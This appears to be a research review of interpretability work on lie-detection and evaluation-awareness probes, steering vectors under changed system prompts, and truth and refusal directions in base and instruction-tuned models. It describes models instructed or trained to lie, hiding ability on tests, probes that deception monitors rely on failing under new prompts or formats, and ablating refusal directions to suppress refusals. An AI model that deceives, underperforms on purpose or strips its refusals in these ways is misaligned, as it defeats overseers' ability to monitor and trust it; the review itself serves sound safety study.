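Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 new pairs of prompts. Sixteen target particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or telling white lies. Seven are controls for behaviours like joking, and the other 34 reword the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT with different combinations of prompt pair, training facts, reply tokens and layer. They scored the probes on 150 replies from three deception datasets and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

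| Choice | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Reply tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The 70% doesn't mean that the layer is unimportant in general, because such shares depend on how widely the researchers vary each choice. In Gemma they tried only three layers, none of them early, while the prompts ranged from blunt orders to lie to long descriptions of an unreliable assistant. If the control pairs were included, they would have widened the range of prompts further, since a probe for joking is unlikely to detect lies.

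Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, because the choice of prompts affected them much more than the choice of facts did. But a probe that had only learned traces of the instruction's wording would show the same pattern. One of their examples suggests that the default probe measures something other than deception. A system prompt told the model to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect its reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. A probe built from prompts about stating or contradicting the facts classified the answer correctly.

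### Whether deception needs specialised probes

The researchers next tested the Gemma probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The single pair of prompts that did best on the validation replies raised the average to 0.721, and the best targeted pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

| Deception in the dataset | Default probe | Best targeted probe | Prompts that suited it |
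|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 | giving the convenient answer even if inaccurate |
| Hiding ability on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 | concealing knowledge or context |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | fabricating information |
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 | almost no gain from targeting |

The largest gain, from an AUROC of 0.374 to 0.697, comes mostly from getting the probe's sign right. Reversing the default probe's sign would raise its AUROC to 0.626, but a developer would need labelled examples to know that the sign was wrong.

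She would also need labels to choose the best probe for each dataset, as the researchers did. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the choice wasn't just luck. But with labels from the target situation, she could train a native probe instead, and native probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Specialised prompts are therefore most useful when she knows what kind of deception to expect but has no examples of it.

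For that case, Natarajan and colleagues generated a test set for each of the sixteen kinds of deception. The matching probe was among the best three in eight of the sixteen sets, where chance would give about three, and beat the default probe in twelve. So matching the probe to the kind of deception helps, though not reliably. They also prompted the model to deceive in these tests, using different wording from the training prompts. A probe that detects the instruction to deceive could do well on these tests and still miss deception that no one requested.

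The sixteen probes overlap in what they detect. When grouped by how closely their scores agreed, they fell into four clusters, which don't match the meaning of the prompts very well. The "forgery" prompt asks for fabricated details or evidence, and the "counterfeit" prompt asks for fake sources or evidence. But the forgery probe is grouped with those for white lies and exaggeration, while the counterfeit probe is in a cluster of its own. This is easier to explain if the probes depend on the prompts' wording as well as the kind of deception.

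The results suggest that one general pair of honesty prompts is a poor basis for detecting every kind of deception, but they don't show that a developer needs a separate probe for each kind. The "universal" probe in this comparison came from one pair of prompts, and a probe trained on many pairs might do better, as training on combined datasets did in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

### When the format matches the label

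The same problem arises without system prompts whenever a feature of the text always accompanies the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions have a rigid format, often with lettered options, so the probes could be detecting the format.

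Devbunova separately varied the purpose and format of prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests as benchmark questions, and the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark, served as evaluation prompts in a casual format. Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the original, length-matched benchmark questions and user requests, and a paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

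| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of test dialogues | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the format. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the errors came from the layout rather than the tone. Some rewritten questions initially included answers by accident. With those answers left in, the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions, which would have made the probe look more reliable than it was.

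The paired probe's success is less conclusive. Devbunova tested the standard probe on two unseen kinds of prompt, but tested the paired probe on held-out examples of the same four kinds it had trained on. The paired probe could therefore have learned to recognise MuTual's dialogues and DeepSeek's rewriting style without representing evaluation. The first line of a dialogue also gives little sign that it comes from a test, so the standard probe's 0% there may not be a mistake. Testing the paired probe on a new benchmark and a new source of user requests, each in both formats, would show whether it had learned more than how to recognise the four sources.

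Larger models may depend less on format when judging whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that when models below 5 billion parameters called a prompt a test, over 90% of the reasons they gave were formatting and artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion parameters, the share was only about 60%. These are the models' stated reasons, which may differ from what a probe detects in their activations.

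## Using a direction under a different system prompt

When researchers build a contrast from system prompts, the prompts leave traces in the direction. A developer who uses a finished direction keeps it fixed while the system prompt changes, whenever a customer writes new instructions or the product takes on a new role. She needs to know whether the direction still steers the model and whether a probe built on it still measures the same property.

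### Steering after a change of instructions

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of steering under changed instructions. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of two-choice questions, most of them about a single opinion or trait, such as a desire to avoid being shut down. For each set, they computed a difference in mean activations at the answer letter, then added it at the last token of new prompts.

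To measure the effect, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the trait and subtracted its score for the other answer. They averaged this difference over the questions at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the seven averages. The slope of the line is the steerability $s(v, D)$ of vector $v$ on questions $D$. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away from the trait.

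Relative steerability compares a transferred vector with a native one. If $v_A$ comes from prompt setting $A$, $v_B$ comes from setting $B$, and $D_B$ is the set of questions as they appear in $B$, then

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

If the native vector has a slope of 2 and the transferred one a slope of 1.5, the relative steerability is 0.75. The ratio becomes erratic when the native slope is close to zero, so the researchers left cases with a slope below 0.25 out of their analysis of it. They also gave the vectors for each behaviour the same length, so differences in length can't explain the results.

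The changed prompts contained a one-sentence instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." The instruction either replaced the default system prompt or came at the start of the user's message. The main results cover four shifts.

| Shift | Extraction | Use |
|---|---|---|
| BASE → USER_POS | default system prompt | default system prompt, user message encourages the trait |
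| BASE → USER_NEG | default system prompt | default system prompt, user message discourages the trait |
| SYS_POS → USER_NEG | system prompt encourages the trait | default system prompt, user message discourages the trait |
| SYS_NEG → USER_POS | system prompt discourages the trait | default system prompt, user message encourages the trait |

Only the two shifts that start from SYS_POS or SYS_NEG change the system prompt, and both also change the user's message. In all four shifts, the researchers steer the model under the default system prompt. The results therefore don't cover the usual case for developers, who extract a vector under an ordinary system prompt and use it under a special one.

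Vectors that steered well under their own system prompt generally still did so under a different one. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Rank correlation only measures how well the vectors keep their order, so it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect. On average, the vectors steered less well after the change, particularly in Qwen, and a few changed a great deal.

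How well a vector steered depended mostly on the behaviour. The correlation between steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.769 when the system prompt was unchanged and 0.586 when it was changed. A behaviour that is hard to steer in one model is therefore likely to be hard to steer in another, whether or not the system prompt changes.

Tan and colleagues also compared relative steerability with how much the unsteered model's behaviour differed between the two prompts. The correlations were weak, at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. Vectors transferred slightly better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

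The same difference in behaviour correlated more strongly with the cosine between the vectors (−0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen). Instructions that change the model's behaviour therefore tend to rotate the extracted vector, but a rotated vector may still steer the model. Noise may explain part of the contrast, because relative steerability is the ratio of two estimated slopes, and errors in both weaken any correlation.

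### How an instruction to lie changes the truth direction

Changing the system prompt can affect a direction much more when the new prompt reverses the model's answers. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed a truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under a control prompt that left the model honest, and another under each of 156 system prompts instructing it to lie, such as "Give answers that oppose what is true." Each direction is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. For the main analysis, they kept only the trials in which the model followed the prompt.

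The honest and lying directions were roughly parallel in the early layers. Their cosine began to fall at around layer 9, reached zero in the middle layers and was negative in the later ones. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) had already found this pattern in probes on attention-head outputs. Many probes transferred between honest and lying prompts in the early and middle layers, but in later layers the probes for the two prompts pointed in opposite directions. The paper suggests that the model first estimates whether the statement is true, then negates that estimate at around layers 19 to 23.

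To compare prompts, Yang and colleagues reduced each sequence of cosines to one number. If $c_i$ is the cosine at layer $i$, their rotation metric is the largest drop from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half:

$$r = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{early},\; j \,\in\, \text{late}} (c_i - c_j)$$

They also applied it to three other tasks. In the sycophancy task, the system prompt instructed the model to agree with the user, who stated a wrong opinion. The spatial task was to state which side of a table a plant was on from the viewpoint of Alice or of Bob, who sat opposite her. The hallucination task, which served as a negative control, compared questions the model reliably got right with ones it reliably got wrong. The p-values come from repeating the calculation 10,000 times with shuffled labels.

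| Task | System prompts | Rotation metric (mean ± standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 ± 0.235 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial viewpoint | 20 | 1.402 ± 0.026 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 ± 0.122 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 ± 0.089 | 0.0003 |

In the average case, the honest and lying directions are well short of opposite in the later layers, although the paper describes them as nearly opposite. If a pair of directions starts with a cosine of 1 and the largest drop is 1.447, the lowest late cosine is about −0.45, an angle of 117 degrees. Even a prompt at the upper quartile, with a drop of 1.595, would reach only about −0.6, whereas opposite directions would need a drop close to 2.

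The metric should also be compared with the negative control's score of 0.881 rather than with zero. With 32 layers, the metric is the largest of 256 differences, so it will rarely be small. Lying scored about 0.57 above the control.

The result for sycophancy is no better than shuffled labels would give. The task's design is also a problem, because the user always calls true statements false and false statements true. A direction that encoded only the user's opinion would therefore separate true statements from false ones perfectly.

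The wording of the lying prompt mattered less than whether the model obeyed it. When the model lied as told, the middle half of the prompts had values between 1.336 and 1.595. When it didn't, the average was 1.030, though this comes from only six prompts. The pattern was also noisier in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which less often lied when told to.

### Truth or the coming answer

The rotation may occur because the model represents truth differently when it lies, or because it represents truth in the same way and also represents the answer it is about to give. That answer always matches the truth when the model is honest and never does when it lies, so the difference in means between true and false statements includes both truth and the upcoming answer.

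Suppose that one part of the direction, $t$, tracks the truth of the statement, and another part, $a$, tracks the coming answer. The honest and lying directions are then

$$r_H = t + a, \qquad r_L = t - a$$

If $t$ and $a$ are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is

$$\cos(r_H, r_L) = \frac{\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert a\rVert^2}$$

In early layers, where the model hasn't determined its answer, $a$ is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. As $a$ grows, the cosine falls to zero and then becomes negative. It reaches −0.45 when the answer part is only 1.6 times as long as the truth part. The measured direction therefore rotates from layer to layer, as Yang and colleagues observed, even though neither part rotates.

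Their spatial task fits this account. The plant stays in the same place whether the question is about Alice's view or Bob's, and only the correct answer changes, yet the direction rotated almost as much as it did for lying. Another possibility, and the researchers' own interpretation, is that the model works out Bob's view by transforming its representation of the plant's position.

The researchers also copied the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. A few heads, the strongest in layers 13 to 15, both pushed the model towards the lie and rotated the direction, while randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers take this as evidence that the two effects have a common cause, not as proof that the rotation produces the lie. If the direction rotates because the answer part changes sign, the two effects would have to appear together.

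Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. The deceptive instruction reduced accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10% in Llama and from 98% to 16% in Gemma. Linear probes at the last token before the answer predicted the answer the instruction called for under all three conditions, most accurately at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

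From this they conclude that a single boundary works under all three instructions and that the model retains its knowledge of the facts. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and the probes for the truthful and deceptive instructions could point in opposite directions. The labels also can't distinguish a probe that detects the truth from one that detects the coming answer, because the answer required under the deceptive instruction is always the opposite of the truth.

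Their other main result comes from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average features under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, whereas those under truthful and neutral instructions kept a cosine similarity above 0.95. Long and colleagues interpret the divergence as a change in the model's truth axis, but they averaged over both true and false statements, which measures the shift that the instruction causes in all activations. That shift cancels in a difference in means, so it doesn't show that the truth direction has rotated.

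A researcher can separate the two explanations by training one probe on honest and lying trials together, with both labeled by the truth. In the equations above, adding $r_H$ and $r_L$ cancels the answer part and leaves $2t$. If lying had reversed the model's representation of truth, the sum would be zero and no such probe could work.

Jayabahu ran this experiment with the game in which a model tells allies the truth about a secret bit and lies about it to rivals. Two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, had only a system prompt telling them to deceive rivals, with no special training. In the last layer, probes trained on ally trials alone had AUROCs of 0.015 in Gemma and 0.019 in Qwen when tested on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in both models. The prompt assigned new letters to the two answers on every trial, so the probes couldn't succeed by learning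 which letter came next.

The true bit is the answer the model is about to give, reversed if the questioner is a rival. A linear probe can't compute that reversal from the answer and the questioner's identity alone, so the activations must contain the bit in a more direct form, even when the model is about to give a false answer.

This supports the view that the model represents both the truth and the answer it is about to give, although the probe may only be detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version of the game, the model has to compare two quantities to work out the bit. The probe for an instructed Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which a copied token wouldn't explain. In a repeat run, though, the model lied to rivals only 55% of the time, so this version is weaker evidence about reliable lying.

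Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on their rival trials, so the probes didn't reverse when the answer no longer depended on the bit. But whether a probe reverses doesn't depend only on the model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals about 80% of the time under two differently worded system prompts, yet the probes trained on ally trials scored 0.998 under one prompt and 0.080 under the other.

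### One probe across many system prompts

Jayabahu trained a new probe under each system prompt, so the gap between those two scores may reflect a change in the probe rather than in the model. He tested this by training one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt and applying it unchanged under 14 others. The fixed probe's AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while that of the retrained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The fixed probe scored 0.986 under the prompt where the retrained probe scored 0.080, although both classified ally trials perfectly.

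Retraining a probe for every new system prompt can thus give worse results when the training examples don't separate truth from the expected answer. But the fixed probe's accuracy on ally trials fell below 100% under four of the 14 prompts, in one case to 79%, so a developer would still have to check the threshold.

Jayabahu didn't try other reference prompts, so it's unclear how far the fixed probe's success extends. The results on lying prompts also suggest that a fixed probe can fail. When the honest and lying directions have a negative cosine, a probe along the honest direction scores true statements below false ones, on average, under the lying prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this happens in the later layers for the average prompt that Yang and colleagues tested. A probe in an earlier layer can avoid the reversal if that layer already separates true from false. In several of Jayabahu's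 models, probes trained only on ally trials also ranked rival trials perfectly in earlier layers but reversed the ranking in later ones.

Yang and colleagues tested a classifier that uses activations from all layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was correct 90% of the time on new statements and 77% of the time on system prompts it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 33%. Accuracy fell to 68% when the prompt gave the model a motive to lie, such as making a sale, but didn't tell it to lie.

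Many system prompts assign the model a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes flag falsehoods that a model tells in character. The researchers wrote 15 system prompts for characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered questions in character and as ordinary assistants. The researchers labelled an in-character answer false if it contradicted the ordinary assistant's answer and the assistant's answer was factually correct.

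At first, each true answer came with the ordinary system prompt and each false one with the character's prompt, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. This is closer to how a monitor would be used in a product, where true and false answers appear under the same system prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B with probes trained on different material.

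| Training material | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat template, plus questions that the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements in a chat template | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
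| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements without a template | 0.628 | 0.607 |

The probe trained on true statements after honest or dishonest instructions scored below chance. Natarajan and colleagues used the same design for their deception probes, with only the instruction differing between the two classes. That difference is absent when both answers follow the same system prompt. The probes trained on bare and templated statements used the same facts but different tokens, so the template alone may not explain the gap between them.

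The researchers suspected that many probes track whether an answer follows instructions. To test this, they asked the model to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, then offered it a wrong answer in square brackets and the right one in round brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. The exception scored below chance on two of its four other tests.

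Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the table's top row. In some of its training examples, the system prompt tells the model to answer a factual question wrongly. The training data includes both the right and the wrong answer, labelled by factual accuracy, so the answer that follows the instruction is labelled false. Given this training, the probe's score of 1.000 on the bracket test is unsurprising. Its scores for the 15 characters, which were at least 0.900 in all three models, are stronger evidence because none of those characters appeared in its training data.

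Obedience can't be the only cause of the earlier probes' errors. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the bracket test and on two similar ones, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The new probe may also depend on something that these tests don't vary. The tests used single questions and answers, so it's uncertain whether the new probe would stay accurate as a character develops over a long conversation.

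### Steering newer models

Tan and colleagues also steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, but only under unchanged prompts. Jayabahu used a system prompt to instruct Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals, then tested steering it. He compared a direction from ally trials with one from both ally and rival trials, but didn't move a vector between system prompts. When the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 16% to 93%, depending on how strongly he added the ally direction. The direction from both kinds of trial was far better for detecting the truth, but adding it moved the share only between 37% and 52%.

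The separation into a truth part and an answer part would explain this. The ally direction contains both, and the answer part is closer to the model's output. Training on both kinds of trial removes most of the answer part, which improves the probe and weakens the steering vector. Even the larger effect doesn't show that the model became more honest, because Jayabahu added the same vector regardless of the true bit. A vector that made the model answer "1" more often would also produce more truthful answers whenever the bit was 1.

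In a Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie through reward-based training, steering with the direction from both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a similarly trained Qwen2.5-14B, steering made 57% of answers truthful when the bit was 1, but only at a higher strength than any Jayabahu tried on Gemma. A steering strength that works on a model instructed to deceive may therefore have no effect on one trained to deceive.

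*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that whether a refusal direction affects a model's behavior depends on the active persona. A developer whose system prompts assign different personas should therefore test the direction under each one.

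## Truth and refusal directions in base and instruction-tuned models

Comparing a direction extracted from the base model on bare text with one extracted from the tuned model in its chat template changes both the weights and the input. A low cosine similarity between the two directions could therefore come from either instruction tuning or the template.

### Crossing the model with the template

A researcher can separate the two effects with four directions, one for each combination of model and input.

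| | Bare text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | $r_{00}$ | $r_{01}$ |
| Tuned model | $r_{10}$ | $r_{11}$ |

Comparing $r_{00}$ with $r_{10}$ shows how tuning changed the direction for bare text, and comparing $r_{01}$ with $r_{11}$ shows how it changed the direction inside the template. The rows show the effect of the template, in the base model ($r_{00}$ and $r_{01}$) and in the tuned model ($r_{10}$ and $r_{11}$). The simple comparison, between $r_{00}$ and $r_{11}$, mixes several effects:

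$$r_{11} - r_{00} = (r_{10} - r_{00}) + (r_{01} - r_{00}) + (r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00})$$

The terms on the right are the effect of tuning on bare text, the effect of the template on the base model, and the interaction, which appears only when the tuned model is run with its template. The interaction could be large for refusal because developers train the model to refuse using the template.

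Suppose $r_{00}$ is $(4,0)$, $r_{01}$ and $r_{10}$ are both $(4,1)$, and $r_{11}$ is $(4,6)$. Tuning or the template alone rotates the direction by 14 degrees, but together they rotate it by 56 degrees. A researcher who compared the models only on bare text would conclude that tuning hardly matters, even though it rotates the direction by 42 degrees when both models use the template.

The last content token is the only position where all four directions exist, because bare text has no post-instruction tokens. At the last template token, she can compare only $r_{01}$ with $r_{11}$. To get all four there, she could replace the bare text with a plain transcript, with "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" after it.

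A researcher who uses a chat template with a base model has to check that the model responds sensibly in it. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the base model of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with Qwen's chat template. The base model of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense in Gemma's template, so the researchers changed the label "model" to "assistant" and added colons.

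The text around a request can greatly change how often a base model refuses it. According to a comment under the same post, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain transcript, but 100% when they followed the system prompt of Vicuna, a chat model. Many of these were "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. A base model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

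### Truth directions survive tuning on plain statements

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared truth and refusal directions before and after tuning in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Their main models were the Llama-3.1-8B base model and the official instruct model and Tulu-3 SFT, both trained from it. Tulu-3 SFT had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example replies.

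The truth direction is the difference in mean activations between true and false statements, taken at layer 12 on the last token of each statement. According to the paper's main text, four worked examples preceded each statement, but according to its appendix, the statements stood alone. Either way, the base and instruction-tuned models appear to have received the same text, so the comparison is between $r_{00}$ and $r_{10}$.

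The truth directions of the three Llama models had high cosine similarity. The researchers also trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. The table gives the probes' accuracy for the base and instruct models.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 81.06% | 94.65% | 95.91% |
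| Spanish translations | 97.16% | 95.18% | 98.94% |
| Countries of inventors | 92.72% | 88.73% | 92.18% |
| Classes of animals | 97.20% | 98.75% | 96.46% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.02% | 96.18% | 95.13% |
| Scientific facts | 77.05% | 82.47% | 80.86% |

On the instruct model, the base probe averages 93.2% and the native probe 92.7%, so the base probe transfers without loss. For cities, the base probe does much better on the instruct model than on the base model, where it scores 81%. Since the same direction works well after tuning, the lower score on the base model may reflect overlapping activations or a badly placed threshold.

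High accuracy alone wouldn't show that the directions are nearly the same, but the steering results agree with it. The researchers put four labelled examples before each statement and "This statement is:" after it, then added or subtracted the truth direction. They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over the statements. If this average is $P$ for false statements before steering and $\tilde P$ afterwards, the effect is

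$$\frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

The effect is the share of the possible change that steering achieved. For example, if the average rises from −0.8 to 0.6, the effect is $1.4/1.8$, or 0.78. In the instruct model, the base direction's effects ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across the six sets, and each was within 0.04 of the native direction's effect.

The results for Tulu-3 SFT and for the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B were similar. The researchers left out a Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning because it did no better than guessing on these statements. The evidence that tuning preserves the truth direction therefore comes only from models that did better than guessing.

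Du and colleagues copied whole activations between base models and their tuned versions. While one model processed a false statement, they replaced one of its activations with the other model's activation from a matching true statement, then measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The researchers conclude that tuned models can still use the base model's representations of facts and have also developed new ones.

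None of these tests involves a truth direction from a chat template, $r_{11}$. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction in an instruct model can rotate considerably when the statement appears inside a question and the researcher reads the activation after "Answer:". A truth direction from a base model should therefore work on plain statements in the tuned model, but it needs to be tested separately in conversations.

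### Refusal directions under different templates

To find refusal directions, Du and colleagues used the official chat templates for the tuned models and wrote templates for the base models, aiming for the best output. Like Arditi and colleagues, they chose the layer and token position that gave the most effective direction in each model.

| Model family | Template for the base model | Read position in the base model | Read position in the instruct model |
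|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | plain transcript | fourth token from the end | last token |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Qwen's chat format | last token | last token |
| Gemma-2-9B | close copy of Gemma's chat template | last token | last token |

The base direction in Llama had very low cosine similarity with the directions from Tulu-3 SFT and the instruct model. But the weights, the template and the token position all differed between the base direction and the other two. In the plain transcript, a line break, the label "Assistant" and a colon follow the request, so the fourth token from the end is probably the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues found that directions from the last content token and the last template token can have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 within a single tuned model. The low similarity in Llama might therefore have appeared even if tuning had changed nothing.

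This also weakens the contrast Du and colleagues draw between truth and refusal. They extracted truth directions from the same kind of text, layer and position in every Llama model, but extracted refusal directions from different templates and positions.

Du and colleagues ablated each direction on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The table gives the share of requests refused.

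| Model tested | Origin of the direction | Harmful requests, direction ablated | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | no intervention | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| | base | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Llama SFT (Tulu-3) | no intervention | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| | SFT | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| | base | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Llama instruct | no intervention | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| | instruct | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| | SFT | 0.36 | 0.98 |
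| | base | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Qwen instruct | no intervention | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| | instruct | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| | base | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Gemma instruct | no intervention | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| | instruct | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| | base | 0.87 | 0.09 |

The refusal direction extracted from the base model fails to control refusal in the Llama instruct model. Ablating it leaves the refusal rate on harmful requests at 0.95, while ablating the instruct model's own direction reduces the rate to 0.01. Adding the base direction on harmless requests raises their refusal rate only to 0.08.

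The base direction isn't very effective in the base model either. Ablating it lowered the refusal rate from 0.21 to 0.17, a difference of four requests out of 100 that could easily be chance. Adding it induced refusals in only 59% of harmless requests. Part of its failure in the instruct model may therefore come from a poor direction rather than a change in how the model represents refusal.

The Gemma result is better evidence for such a change. The templates nearly matched, and the researchers read both directions at layer 23 and the last token position. The base direction still had only about a tenth of the native direction's effect in both tests. The final tokens may have differed, though, because the base template ended with "assistant:" where the official one has "model".

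### Why adding and ablating can disagree

In two of the models Du and colleagues tested, the base direction worked well for one kind of intervention and poorly for the other. In Tulu-3 SFT, adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but ablating it changed nothing. In Qwen, adding it produced only 37% of the native effect, but ablating it reduced the refusal rate from 85% to 13%, which is 89% of the native effect.

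Some of this follows from the geometry. Suppose that refusal depends only on an activation's component along the native direction, and that the transferred direction has a cosine of $c$ with it. Adding a transferred vector of length $L$ then raises the component by $cL$. Ablating the transferred direction from an activation that lies along the native one multiplies its component by

$$1 - c^2$$

If a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the model's native direction, adding it has 30% of the effect of adding a native vector of equal length, but ablating it removes only 9% of the activation's component along the native direction. A poorly aligned direction can therefore induce refusals if the added vector is long enough, even though ablating it does almost nothing.

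This fits the result for Tulu-3 SFT, but ablation was a weak test there because ablating even the native direction only lowered refusals to 0.79. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model more likely to refuse, and that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, reduced this tendency in the instruct model. However, Tulu-3 SFT and the official instruct model come from separate training runs on different data, so many other differences could explain why the base direction induced refusals in one and not the other.

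The opposite pattern in Qwen is probably related to the vectors' lengths. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, and the base vector may have been much shorter than the native one. Ablation doesn't depend on length, so it would still work if the two vectors pointed in similar directions. If their cosine similarity were 0.9, for example, ablating the base vector would remove 81% of the component along the native vector. Steering with both vectors at equal length would test this explanation.

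Du and colleagues describe the transfer in Qwen as unsuccessful. That is reasonable for addition, but ablation transferred fairly well. The two models' templates and read positions also matched best in Qwen, although the official template may have inserted a default system prompt, as Qwen2.5's does. Overall, the transfer failed in Gemma and partly succeeded in Qwen, while the Llama comparison changed too many conditions at once.

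### Chat directions in base models

Arditi and colleagues projected a base model's activations onto the refusal direction from its chat version, and the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The chat direction therefore works as a probe in the base model, but this doesn't show which direction they would have found by extracting one from the base model itself.

Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of instructions to extract refusal directions from both base and chat models, then steered the base models of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B with them. Without steering, the base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Adding a refusal direction from either version made the base models refuse over 88% of the harmful requests.

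Ablating the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals in the base Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers conclude that tuning strengthened an existing refusal mechanism. Unlike Du and colleagues, they could adjust the strength of the added vector, so a difference in vector length mattered less.

In the LLaMA 1 base model, however, adding a refusal direction induced refusals and ablating it did not suppress them. In Vicuna, the chat model trained from LLaMA 1, ablating Vicuna's own direction suppressed refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. Steering with the base direction also tended to produce incompetent refusals, whereas Vicuna normally gives long moral explanations.

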